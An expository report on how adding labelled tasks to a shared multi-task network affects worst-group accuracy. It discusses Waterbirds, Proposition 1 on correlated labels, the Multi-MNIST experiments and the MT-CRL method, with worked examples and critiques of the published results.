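# How adding labelled tasks to a shared network changes accuracy on its worst subgroup

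## Shared networks, subgroups and the effect of one more task

Multi-task learning is the training of one neural network on several tasks at once. For example, a network that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds might also have to name the species or say whether the picture contains a lake. Engineers do this to save computation, and because what the network learns from one task sometimes helps it with another. But sometimes the tasks interfere with each other. Researchers mostly judge the outcome by average accuracy or loss, which can improve while results for a small subgroup of difficult examples get worse. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, called the effect on the worst-off subgroup underexplored. This report covers that effect when a developer adds one more labelled task.

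### One encoder, several heads

A shared network consists of an encoder and one small output layer, called a head, for each task. The encoder holds most of the weights and turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called features. Each head turns these features into an answer for its task. The target task is the one whose accuracy is of interest, and any other task in the same training run is an added task. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023) use this standard form in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, with one head for the target task and a separate head for each added task. An added task is labelled if people or records supply its answers, and self-supervised if the answers come from the input itself, as in restoring a blurred picture. The single-task baseline is the same network trained on the target task alone.

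Training lowers a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, where a loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are:

L = wₜLₜ + w₁L₁ + … + wₖLₖ

Here Lₜ is the loss on the target task, L₁ to Lₖ are the losses on the added tasks, and the developer chooses the weights w. Setting every added weight to zero gives the single-task baseline. If the added weights are very high, the network may never learn the target task properly. Pooling all the training examples and averaging the loss over them also sets the weights implicitly, because a task with ten times the examples counts about ten times as much.

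Each head depends on its own task's loss only, but every task changes the encoder. Suppose training takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the loss of added task j. To a first approximation the target's loss then changes by

−η (∇Lₜ · ∇Lⱼ)

where ∇L, the gradient, is the direction in the encoder's weights along which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, the product is positive and the step taken for task j lowers the target's loss as well. If they point in opposite directions, it raises it. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, build a measure of affinity between tasks out of this product, divided by the target's loss and averaged over all the steps of training.

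The same arithmetic applies to any subset of the target task's data. One training step can lower the loss on several thousand ordinary photographs and raise it on a few dozen unusual ones, and the average loss will still improve.

### The worst group

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, making the background a misleading cue to the type of bird. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds have water behind them and 95 per cent of landbirds have land. A group is a subset of examples that researchers fix in advance, usually one combination of a label and an attribute. In Waterbirds, bird type and background give four groups, the smallest of which, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

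*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, slides from a 2021 conference talk) reports how ordinary training performs in this case. Average accuracy is 97.3 per cent, but accuracy is only 72.6 per cent for waterbirds on land and 73.3 per cent for landbirds on water. The two groups with the expected background reach 96.3 per cent (waterbirds on water) and 99.3 per cent (landbirds on land). Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 72.6 per cent. Computing it requires group labels, which are annotations of which group each example belongs to.

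Sagawa and colleagues put extra examples of the rare groups into the test set to measure their accuracy properly, then weight each group by its share of the training set when they report an average. The slides' figures agree with that weighting, which would explain an average of 97.3 with two of the four groups near 73. Waterbirds on land have a weight of about 1.2 per cent, so a network that got all of them wrong would still average about 96.5. A plain mean of the four groups would be 85.4.

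The background causes the gap. It is called a spurious feature because it predicts the label in most of the training data but not in every group. The shape of the bill is a core feature, which determines the label in every group. Training examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label are called minority examples, and Waterbirds has roughly 240 of them.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, reduce the situation to a simulation. A label y and an attribute a each take the value 1 or −1, and the two agree in 90 per cent of the training examples. The core features are random numbers centred on y with a variance of 100, and the spurious features are random numbers centred on a with a variance of 1. The spurious features therefore indicate the label much more clearly than the core features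 do in nine examples out of ten, but are misleading in the tenth.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can leave a small group behind in two ways. The simpler one occurs when the network cannot fit every training example. Some errors are then unavoidable, and they raise the average loss least if they fall on a group with few examples. Sagawa and colleagues created this case in their 2019 paper by putting a strong penalty on large weights. Ordinary training then got 97.6 per cent of the Waterbirds training images right overall, but only 35.7 per cent in the worst group.

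Large networks can usually fit all their training data, but that does not remove the problem. With the default, weak penalty, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds with misleading backgrounds, but scored only 60.0 per cent on the worst group at test time. In the 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large network can use the background for the majority and memorise the exceptions one by one. This takes less memorising than relying on the noisier core features would, but it does not help the network classify new exceptions. In their simulation, larger models did worse on the worst group even with extra weight on the minority examples. The harm from size disappeared when they replaced the spurious features with noise or made the groups equally large.

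Later experiments with added tasks use two methods that directly target worst-group accuracy as comparisons. One is group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), from a 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues. It minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss by giving more weight during training to groups whose loss is high. It needs a group label for every training example. It also needs strong regularisation, through a penalty or early stopping, to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, because a perfect fit leaves no group with any loss to reduce.

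Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) needs no group labels on the training set. It trains an ordinary network briefly, collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, and then trains a second network on data in which those examples are repeated many times. On Waterbirds it reached 86.7 per cent worst-group accuracy, against 72.6 for ordinary training and 91.4 for group DRO. However, the developer has to choose settings such as the length of the first run, and Liu and colleagues use a smaller validation set with group labels to do this. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent, below ordinary training.

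Recent papers still use these older methods as baselines. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes both among its eight baselines, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares its method with group DRO on Waterbirds and several other datasets.

### The marginal effect of a task

Write WGA(T) for the target's worst-group accuracy after training on a set of tasks T. Take the target task t, a set S of tasks that are already in the mix, and a candidate task j. The marginal effect of j is

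Δ(j | S) = WGA({t} ∪ S ∪ {j}) − WGA({t} ∪ S)

If S is empty, the last term is the single-task baseline. (Two training runs with different random seeds give different values, so any measured Δ is an estimate, and for small groups often a rough one.)

The marginal effect on worst-group accuracy differs from the measure that most of the multi-task literature uses. Ayman and colleagues define a task's gain as the relative reduction in its loss over the whole test set when it is trained jointly rather than alone. That loss can improve while worst-group accuracy falls, or the reverse. The marginal effect also differs from negative transfer. Li and colleagues and *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) both use that term to mean that the target task does worse in joint training than alone. An added task can have a negative marginal effect even when the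 target still does better in joint training than alone.

An example with invented numbers for Waterbirds and two candidate tasks, A and B, shows why S has to be in the formula. Accuracy on the two groups with the expected background stays above 90 per cent throughout.

| Tasks in training | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 70 | 78 | 70 |
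| Target and A | 82 | 76 | 76 |
| Target and B | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Target, A and B | 87 | 73 | 73 |

Task B raises accuracy on waterbirds on land by 5 points and lowers it on landbirds on water by 3, whether it is added to the target alone or after task A. Added to the target alone, it raises worst-group accuracy from 70 to 75, so Δ(B | ∅) = +5. Added after A, it lowers worst-group accuracy from 76 to 73, so Δ(B | {A}) = −3. The sign changes because A has already lifted waterbirds on land out of last place, so the worst group is now landbirds on water, which B harms. A and B together still beat the baseline by 3 points, so the pair does not count as negative transfer, but worst-group accuracy is 3 points higher with A alone.

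In the example, the effects on each group simply add up. For performance on whole tasks, the evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) estimates the result for three or more tasks by averaging the results for pairs, which worked fairly well although it ignores interactions. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) reports that the affinity between two tasks stays much the same when the other tasks trained with them change. However, in *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023), Ayman and colleagues find that the average of pairwise gains is a useful predictor but not a sufficient one, and they argue that pairs alone cannot fully capture what happens in a larger set.

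Effects on the worst group are harder to predict, since even when tasks have additive effects on each group's accuracy, their effects on the minimum are not additive. Testing every combination is impractical because k candidate tasks form 2ᵏ sets, so twenty candidates would take over a million training runs.

### What two tasks can have in common

The common advice is to add tasks that are "related" to the target. "Related" can have four different meanings, and a task can be related in one sense but not the others.

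Two tasks share inputs if they use the same or similar photographs. Sharing inputs does little to guarantee that training them together will help. Li and colleagues give the example of weak supervision, where many rough rules label the same texts and the noisy labels cause negative transfer even though the inputs are identical. Two tasks share core features if the same properties determine both answers. For example, identifying a bird's species and telling a waterbird from a landbird both require looking at its bill and plumage.

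Two tasks share spurious features if the same shortcut works for both in the training data. For example, if most photographs of gulls show the sea, a model can use the background to help answer both "is this a gull?" and "is this a waterbird?" Two tasks have correlated labels if knowing one answer helps in guessing the other. In the Waterbirds training set, the answer to "is there water behind the bird?" matches the bird type 95 per cent of the time, although the question isn't about anatomy. Label correlations are dangerous largely because they can disappear outside the training data. In the Waterbirds test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the answers match only as often as chance would predict.

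The water question also shows why it helps to specify which kind of overlap is meant. Its core feature is the background, which is the target's spurious feature. It is therefore about as related to the target as a task can be when judged by correlated labels, but unrelated when judged by shared core features.

Added tasks also differ in whether they bring new images. A developer can add more labels to the photographs already in the training set, which leaves the number of waterbirds on land at 56, or add a second dataset with its own labels. The second dataset may include hundreds of waterbirds on land, and the encoder trains on those images even if they lack the target task's label. If worst-group accuracy then rises, it is unclear whether the new task or the extra data caused the gain.

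Both designs are common. Li and colleagues treat the growth in data as the premise of multi-task learning. Kulkarni and colleagues instead build their added task from the target task's own examples, because their main comparison, Just Train Twice, also gets no outside data.

### Two opposed expectations

The argument that an added task helps the worst subgroup assumes that the shared encoder can carry only limited information. Features then compete for space, and one that lowers the loss on two tasks has an advantage over one that lowers it on a single task. Kulkarni and colleagues expect such a network to rely on features that are useful for both tasks, which are the target task's core features if the added task is well chosen. They require that the added task favour core features over spurious ones and that the shared layer be limited enough in capacity for features to compete, since a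 network with spare capacity can keep the shortcut alongside everything else. Their own added task is self-supervised. With labelled tasks, the same competition can also favour the background if both tasks can use it.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* that sharing an encoder can also encourage a network to use spurious features. The encoder has to hold the features that every task requires, so each task's head can use the core features of the other tasks, which may be spurious for its own. The risk grows with the number of tasks. In their example, a network learns to recognise both cows and scenery. The scenery task forces the encoder to represent pasture, and because cows in the training pictures mostly stand in pastures, the cow head can use pasture to predict cows. They also prove, for a simple case, that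 correlated labels lead the best predictor in training to use such features. But they compare this network with a single-task network whose own data contain no spurious feature, so it is free to drop the scenery. The single-task baseline on Waterbirds already relies on the background, so the comparison does not apply there, and their argument does not establish how much more harm an added task could do.

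## Two digits in one image: when the labels of two tasks are correlated

A network takes an image of two handwritten digits side by side and predicts the one on the right. The added task is to predict the one on the left. The tasks share inputs but no core features, because the left half of the image does not determine the digit on the right. But if some pairs of digits are more common than others in the training data, the labels are correlated, and the left digit becomes a spurious feature for the right-hand task. Hu and colleagues use this setup to test their argument that a shared encoder, which has to represent both digits, makes it easier for each head to rely on the wrong digit.

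### Proposition 1

The theoretical argument uses two labels, A and B, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. They agree with probability m, which may change after training. Each label has its own feature. In one dimension, with convenient scaling, the features x and z are normally distributed, x with mean A and variance σ², and z with mean B and variance τ². So x is the core feature for A, and z is related to A only through the agreement between the labels.

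Proposition 1 states that if m is not 0.5, the best possible classifier for A gives z a non-zero weight. The proof applies Bayes' rule. Given both features, the log-odds that A is 1 rather than −1 are

2x/σ² + ln[(m eᵘ + (1 − m) e⁻ᵘ) / (m e⁻ᵘ + (1 − m) eᵘ)], where u = z/τ²

If m is 0.5, the fraction equals 1, its logarithm is zero and z drops out. If m is 1, the second term becomes 2z/τ², and z counts as evidence in the same way as x. For values in between, the second term levels off at ln(m/(1 − m)) as z grows, because even knowing B for certain gives only m to 1 − m odds on A. "Weight" is therefore a slightly loose word, since the second term is not a fixed multiple of z.

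The proposition also covers uncorrelated labels. With m at 0.5 and limited training data, a classifier will still give z some weight, because chance leaves some correlation between x and z in a finite sample. Hu and colleagues prove this for linear regression with one irrelevant input, and show that the extra input cannot reduce the expected error when there are more examples than inputs. This is ordinary overfitting, and it applies to any irrelevant feature.

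### A worked example

Suppose x has a variance of 1, the network reads B exactly, and the labels agree in 90 per cent of training examples. The two labels give four groups, two where they agree and two where they disagree.

A classifier that uses x alone predicts A = 1 when x is above zero. If A is 1, then x has a mean of 1, so the prediction is right unless x falls more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. The error rate is the same for A = −1 and does not depend on B, so the accuracy is 84.1 per cent in every group.

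A classifier that uses both the core feature and B has log-odds of 2x from the core feature, plus or minus ln 9 (about 2.20) from B. It answers 1 when 2x + 2.20B is above zero, so knowing B moves the threshold on x from 0 to −1.10B.

- Where the labels agree, say A = B = 1, x only has to exceed −1.10. This is 2.10 standard deviations below its mean, so the classifier is right 98.2 per cent of the time.
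- Where they disagree, say A = 1 and B = −1, x has to exceed 1.10, which is slightly above its mean. The classifier is right 46.1 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss.
- The average is 0.9 × 98.2 + 0.1 × 46.1 = 93.0 per cent.

Using B raises average accuracy by 9 points and lowers worst-group accuracy by 38. The same calculation for other rates of agreement gives:

| Agreement in training (m) | Labels agree | Labels disagree | Average |
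|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.7 | 92.3 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| 0.8 | 95.5 | 62.1 | 88.8 |
| 0.9 | 98.2 | 46.1 | 93.0 |
| 0.95 | 99.3 | 31.8 | 96.0 |

Even a mild correlation (m = 0.7) lowers accuracy on the worst group by 12 points, while raising the average by 2. Average accuracy also falls if the correlation weakens after training. The classifier trained at m = 0.9 is more accurate than the one that uses x alone only if the labels agree in more than about 73 per cent of new examples. If they agree in half, its accuracy is 72.1 per cent.

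The damage also depends on how noisy the core feature is. With a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, a classifier that uses x alone is 97.7 per cent accurate. The classifier that uses both then scores 92.7 per cent where the labels disagree, a loss of 5 points instead of 38. With no noise, using B does not improve accuracy.

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, found the same dependence on noise. They fitted a regression that predicts two quantities with a correlation of 0.8 from noisy measurements of both. It gave each quantity's own measurement a weight of 0.81 and the other measurement 0.14. It explained 91.9 per cent of the variance while the correlation held and 87.6 per cent once it was gone. A version constrained to keep the two estimates separate explained 90.9 per cent in both cases, so using the correlation added one point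 while it held and lost more than three once it was gone. The loss was greatest when the correlation was strong and the noise was moderate.

The next experiment used images of two digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8, with matching pairs more common than mixed ones. The effect was clear only when parts of the digits were covered, because ordinary training already did well on clean images.

### The experiments on Multi-SEM and Multi-MNIST

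Hu and colleagues compare single-task and joint training on two synthetic datasets. One, Multi-SEM (SEM stands for structural equation model), consists of random numbers. As in the proposition, two binary labels each produce their own normally distributed features, and the labels agree at different rates in training and test.

Each Multi-MNIST image shows two digits side by side, taken from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten digits make 100 ordered pairs. Hu and colleagues shuffle the pairs and divide them 3:1:1 between training, validation and test, with 10,000 images for each pair. In training, a 3 on the left therefore appears with only six different digits on the right, on average. The other four appear beside it only in validation and test, so a network that learned to rule them out will be misled on every one of those images.

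As well as accuracy, they measure how strongly a network's output depends on the wrong features. They take the gradient of the output for the correct label with respect to each input feature, which tells them how much the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Adding up the absolute gradients over the dataset gives a total G for each feature. The spurious score is the share of the total that falls on non-core features:

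spurious score = Σ G(non-core features) / Σ G(all features)

A right-digit classifier that ignores the left half of the image scores 0, and one that is equally sensitive to both halves scores 0.5.

| | Multi-SEM, single-task | Multi-SEM, joint | Multi-MNIST, single-task | Multi-MNIST, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy (%) | 93.1 | 93.6 | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| Validation accuracy (%) | 90.6 | 88.2 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
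| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

Joint training lowers validation accuracy by 2.4 points on Multi-SEM and 2.8 on Multi-MNIST. It fits the training data at least as well as single-task training does, so the tasks are unlikely to have interfered with each other during training. The higher spurious scores are consistent with the joint networks relying more on the wrong features.

On Multi-MNIST, results for each digit vary by 1.5 to 1.9 points between runs, so a single pair of runs could show the opposite effect. The spurious score is also an imperfect guide to harm, since it rose more on Multi-SEM than on Multi-MNIST but accuracy fell slightly less there. A network with random weights would score about 0.5 on the two-digit images, so a high score may partly reflect irrelevant connections that training left in place rather than reliance on the other digit.

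Most of the drop on Multi-MNIST happens even without sharing. The single-task network falls from 98.1 per cent in training to 87.4 per cent on unseen pairs, a loss of 10.7 points, while the joint network loses 14.1. Ordinary overfitting may explain part of both losses, but the single-task network's predictions evidently still depended on the neighbouring digit. Sharing has a larger relative effect on Multi-SEM, where the joint network loses 5.4 points and the single-task network loses 2.5.

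These figures are averages over data with a changed label correlation, not worst-group accuracies. The distinction matters less than usual on Multi-MNIST, because every validation image belongs to a group with no training examples. But the network could still do far worse on one of the twenty unseen pairs than it does on average. On Multi-SEM, the average may combine groups where the shortcut helps with groups where it hurts. If the labels disagree in half of the new examples, and sharing does no harm in the other half, then a 2.4-point fall in the average means that accuracy fell by at least 4.8 points where the labels disagree.

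Funke and colleagues' experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, comes closest to a subgroup result. They trained one network to predict both sex and smiling, using a selection of photographs in which most men smile and most women do not. The network failed on 49 per cent of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25 per cent when they applied their correction for correlated labels. Both versions learned both labels, so the difference does not isolate the effect of adding a task.

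### From two tasks to eight

An appendix to Hu and colleagues' paper extends the comparison to eight tasks. Both kinds of network get worse as the number of tasks rises, and the joint network gets worse faster.

| Number of tasks | Accuracy, single-task (%) | Accuracy, joint (%) | Spurious score, single-task | Spurious score, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4 | 84.6 | 0.261 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 0.354 | 0.429 |
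| 8 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 0.435 | 0.594 |

The gap in accuracy stays between 2.3 and 2.8 points up to five tasks, then widens to 4.2, 5.8 and 7.8 points at six, seven and eight. This seems to support the claim that the risk grows with the number of tasks, but single-task accuracy also falls, even though a single-task network has only one task in every row. The likely reason is that each further task adds its own features to the input, and these are correlated with the target's label whether or not the network trains on that task. About 7.7 points of the joint network's 12.7-point decline also appear in single-task training, so sharing can explain only around 5 points.

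The spurious score has a similar problem, because some of its rise is automatic. With eight equal blocks of features, seven are non-core for any one task, so a network with random weights would score about 0.875. There is also an error somewhere in the table, because the caption attributes all the results to Multi-SEM, but the two-task column exactly repeats the Multi-MNIST figures.

### The single-task network sees both digits too

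Proposition 1 does not depend on sharing, because it describes the best classifier for A given x and z, and a single-task network also receives both. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, z follows B and B is correlated with A, so z helps predict A even if nobody labels B. Their assumption that the single-task network is free to drop z does not fit this set-up.

With unlimited data and perfect training, the single-task network in the worked example would move its threshold by 1.10 and score 46.1 per cent on images where the labels disagree. The joint network does the same, so adding task B would have no effect.

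Any difference must come from what the encoder learns from finite data. Suppose, in the same example, that a network trained on A alone learns to read B correctly only 70 per cent of the time, because training on A encourages this only indirectly. Its reading of B then matches A in 66 per cent of examples (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and the best threshold moves by just 0.33. Accuracy is 85.4 per cent on average and 79.6 per cent on the worst group, where the labels disagree. If adding task B teaches the encoder to read B exactly, average accuracy rises by 7.6 points to 93.0 per cent, but worst-group accuracy falls by 33.5 points to 46.1 per cent.

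The 70 per cent figure is invented, but recent theory supports the general mechanism. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) includes a theorem on how features grow in a shared layer. In its simplified model, each training step multiplies a feature's strength by the signal that feature receives, and with two tasks this signal is a weighted average of the signals from each. Suppose the right-hand task gives the right digit a signal of 1 and the left digit 0.5, and the left-hand task does the reverse. If the two digits start equally strong and the network trains on the right-hand task alone, the ratio of the right digit's strength to the left's doubles at every step and reaches about 1,000 to 1 after ten steps. If it trains on both tasks with equal weight, both digits receive a signal of 0.75 and stay equally strong.

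However, the theorem assumes that the two tasks use the same fixed output weights, whereas a separate head can give zero weight to a feature that the encoder represents.

*FlowComposer* (2026) tested directly whether the features for one label contain information about another. It used Troika, an existing model that recognises combinations of an object and an attribute and has a separate branch for each. Features from the attribute branch identified the object far more often than chance, and features from the object branch also identified the attribute more often than chance. The absolute rates were low, at 3.87 and 6.3 per cent on one dataset, and the presence of this information does not prove that the model uses it.

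Correlated data can also mix features together without any labelled tasks, so the two digits can become entangled even when no task is added. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) examined 4,260 models designed to store each property of an image separately, and found that they failed to separate properties that were correlated in the data.

Training details also matter. MNIST digits are mostly easy to read, so the best classifier would need very little help from the neighbouring digit, and Proposition 1 cannot by itself explain a score of 0.261 or 0.328. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies cases where only the core features determine the label perfectly, and connects large learning rates (large steps in training) with less reliance on the spurious features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes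 a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the standard training algorithm favours the shortcut in a simple setting with a single task. Training settings can therefore change the baseline, which may in turn change the measured effect of an added task.

### Results on real data

Hu and colleagues also trained single-task and joint networks on four non-synthetic datasets whose test data differ in some respect from the training data. Joint training mostly did better. On three collections of photographs, single-task networks did worse than ordinary joint training, averaged over the tasks, by 2.5 per cent on Taskonomy (indoor scenes, with different buildings in the test set), 2.4 per cent on CityScape (streets, with different cities) and 12.2 per cent on NYUv2 (indoor scenes of different types).

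The averages include some tasks that joint training harmed. On Taskonomy, it improved five of the eight tasks, including object and scene classification, and harmed three, including the estimation of surface angles. The largest overall gain was on NYUv2, which has only 1,449 images, so the benefit of extra labels for a small dataset may have outweighed any harm from shortcuts. These experiments do not control how the labels are correlated, and their reported results are not broken down by group.

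A more specific example of one task using what a network learned from another comes from MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. Hu and colleagues treat each of its 18 genres as a task. They found that a jointly trained network's predictions for children's films relied on a component that responded to title words such as "strip" and "die", and that this component was harmful on the validation data. They guess that the link is the word "club", which appears in some children's titles and often occurs with those words in crime and war titles. A network trained only on children's films would have less opportunity to learn this link, so the objection about identical inputs is weaker here. But the harm did not show up in the overall average squared error, which was 0.892 for joint training and 0.894 for single-task training.

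### Later theory and a related case

Several later papers adopt Proposition 1 without isolating the effect of sharing. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, restate it for meta-learning, where a network trains on many small tasks to learn new ones quickly. They support it with an experiment on 400 image-classification tasks, in which learning some training tasks first increased the loss on some test tasks. The experiment demonstrates negative transfer, but it does not vary the correlation between labels, so it cannot show that correlated labels are the cause. *Exploring Transferability of Self-Supervised Learning by Task Conflict Calibration* (2025) applies the same proposition to self-supervised tasks.

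Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-MTL*, offer a new result about a neighbouring problem. In their model, an encoder mixes the factors that matter for the tasks with nuisance factors such as lighting, and an angle ψ describes how thoroughly it mixes them. If the variability of the nuisance factors changes after training, there are tasks and changes for which the error rises by at least

c · sin²ψ · (size of the change)

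where c is a positive constant that depends on the task. Methods that only rebalance the tasks' gradients cannot remove this error while ψ stays above zero. But Wu and colleagues assume that the nuisance factors are independent of the relevant ones, and they deliberately set aside changes in the labels. They also take the mixing as given. Their theorem explains why a mixed representation is fragile, and leaves open whether adding a task with correlated labels makes it more mixed.

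*ORCA* (2025), a paper on recommendation systems, describes a subgroup that suffers in practice. It studies networks that predict both whether a user will click on an item and how long the user will then stay. It reports that conventional joint training predicts too many very short and very long visits and too few of moderate length, and it attributes this to a spurious link with the click task. The proposed correction puts extra weight on examples where the click prediction is accurate but the estimate of the visit's length is poor, on the hypothesis that the click task misled the network on these examples.

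Hu and colleagues' remedy, MT-CRL, is designed to limit each task to the parts of the network that hold its core features. Theory also suggests that having several tasks can make this separation easier. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) proves that a model can recover the individual underlying features, up to their order and scale, if it explicitly divides them into causal and spurious ones for each task and the tasks vary enough. The two digits vary in this way, since each is the core feature for one task and spurious for the other. But an ordinary shared network has no such division built in, and each head can lower its training loss by using both digits.

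## Three methods that keep one task from relying on another task's features

MT-CRL (multi-task causal representation learning), the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, builds a division of this kind into the network. It has several smaller encoders, called modules, in place of one. A table A holds a weight between 0 and 1 for every pair of task and module, and the head for task t receives the weighted sum of the modules' outputs:

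ŷₜ = fₜ(Σᵢ Aₜᵢ Φᵢ(x))

Here Φᵢ is module i and fₜ is the head. Hu and colleagues fixed the total size at 128 features, tried between 1 and 128 modules on the two-digit images, and chose eight.

Ideally, some modules would read only the left half of those images and others only the right half, and the right-digit task would give the left-hand modules a weight of zero. Ordinary training does not produce this result, so MT-CRL adds several penalties to the loss.

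### How MT-CRL assigns modules to tasks

One penalty keeps the modules from duplicating each other. For every pair of modules, it adds up the squared correlations between their features over a batch of examples:

λ₁ Σ ‖ρ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)‖², summed over all pairs i < j

where Zᵢ is the output of module i, ρ is the table of correlations and λ₁ sets the strength. This has a drawback if the labels themselves are correlated. A module that reads the left digit perfectly and a module that reads the right digit perfectly will then have correlated outputs, so the penalty also discourages the correct division to some extent.

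Another penalty acts on the table of weights:

λ₂ Σ Aₜᵢ − λ₃ · entropy(each module's share of the total weight)

The sum pushes weights towards zero, so each task uses few modules. The entropy term rewards an even spread of weight over the modules, which stops all the tasks from using the same one or two.

These terms produce a tidy division, but they cannot tell a core feature from a spurious one. That is the job of the last penalty, which compares two environments, meaning two sets of data in which the label correlation may differ. Let gₜᵉ be the gradient of task t's loss in environment e with respect to that task's row of A. It measures how the loss would change if the task relied slightly more on each module. The penalty is the variance of this gradient across environments:

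λ₄ Σₜ (average over e of ‖gₜᵉ − ḡₜ‖²), where ḡₜ is the mean over environments

Suppose, with invented numbers, that increasing the weight on a left-hand module lowers the right-digit task's loss at a rate of 0.3 in one environment and raises it at a rate of 0.1 in the other. The gradients, −0.3 and +0.1, have a variance of 0.04, so the module contributes 0.04 to the penalty. A right-hand module with gradients of −0.30 and −0.28 contributes only 0.0001. Hu and colleagues argue that training under this penalty leaves low weights on modules whose usefulness varies between environments.

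The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an older method that looks for a predictor optimal in every environment at once. With only a few environments, a complex head can satisfy IRM's penalty by overfitting. Hu and colleagues avoid this by holding the heads fixed while they compute the penalty, so the penalty changes only the modules and the table.

Few multi-task datasets come with marked environments, so Hu and colleagues treat the training and validation sets as two environments. This works only if the label correlation differs between the two sets. After an ordinary random split, the correlation would be the same in both, so the shortcut would look equally useful in both and the penalty would not detect it. The Multi-MNIST validation set is suitable because it contains digit pairs that are absent from the training set.

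Using the validation set in this way also gives MT-CRL access to that set's labels during training, although only through the invariance penalty. To compensate, Hu and colleagues added the validation data to every competing method's training set. They also used validation accuracy on Multi-MNIST to choose the penalty strengths, but this seems to matter little, since randomly chosen strengths gave 90.4 per cent instead of 91.5.

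### Results on five datasets

The scores below are relative improvements over plain joint training with the same modular architecture, averaged over the tasks in each dataset. PCGrad removes the conflicting part of the tasks' gradients but does not specifically address shortcuts.

| | Multi-MNIST | MovieLens | Taskonomy | CityScape | NYUv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | +3.3% | +0.2% | −2.5% | −2.4% | −12.2% | −2.7% |
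| PCGrad | +4.5% | +0.2% | +3.1% | +2.1% | +7.4% | +3.5% |
| IRM | +5.0% | +0.4% | +1.1% | +0.6% | −0.1% | +1.4% |
| MT-CRL, no invariance penalty | +5.9% | +0.2% | +3.2% | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.0% |
| MT-CRL | +8.1% | +1.1% | +7.1% | +2.8% | +8.2% | +5.5% |

Plain sharing beat single-task training on three of the five datasets, all three of them photographs, and lost clearly only on the two-digit images. The +0.2 per cent for MovieLens is doubtful because single-task training has the higher average error in the detailed results. Either the sign is wrong or averaging over the 18 genres reverses the order, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

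MT-CRL did better than both single-task training and plain sharing on every dataset. On Taskonomy, it also reversed the harm that plain sharing had done to three tasks. The loss on surface angles, for instance, was 0.138 for a single-task network, 0.141 with plain sharing and 0.125 with MT-CRL.

It is hard to say how much of the 5.5 per cent gain comes from weakening shortcuts. PCGrad gains 3.5 per cent on average and nearly matches MT-CRL on NYUv2, which suggests that much of the gain on photographs comes from reducing ordinary interference between tasks. The invariance penalty, the only part aimed directly at shortcuts, accounts for 2.5 points of the average gain.

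The best evidence for the intended mechanism comes from Multi-MNIST. In the plain modular network, two modules responded to both halves of the image, whereas with MT-CRL each module responded to only one half. MT-CRL reached 91.5 per cent accuracy, against 87.4 for single-task training and 84.6 for plain joint training. Its accuracy fell to 88.2 per cent when the correlation penalty was removed and to 89.1 when the penalties on the table were removed.

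However, the two baseline figures are identical to those in Hu and colleagues' earlier comparison, where the joint network had one shared encoder and the accuracies came from validation data. If the later paper reused those figures, its baselines on this dataset were never trained on the extra data meant to make the comparison fair.

Hu and colleagues did not measure worst-group accuracy on any of the five datasets. The two-digit result comes closest, but it is an average over twenty unseen pairs. The scores on photographs cannot be used to tell whether accuracy fell on any particular kind of image.

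### Later ways of dividing the features

*MIMM-X* (2025), a method for medical images, divides the encoder's output into equal parts, one for the main task and one for each known spurious factor. Extra heads learn to predict the spurious factors from their own parts, while a penalty minimises the mutual information (any statistical dependence, not just linear correlation) between the main task's part and the others. The added labels therefore let the network store the shortcut in a part that the main head cannot access. The method needs a label for every spurious factor. Hu and colleagues had tried a mutual-information penalty with the same kind of estimator, but found it unstable and no better than penalising correlations.

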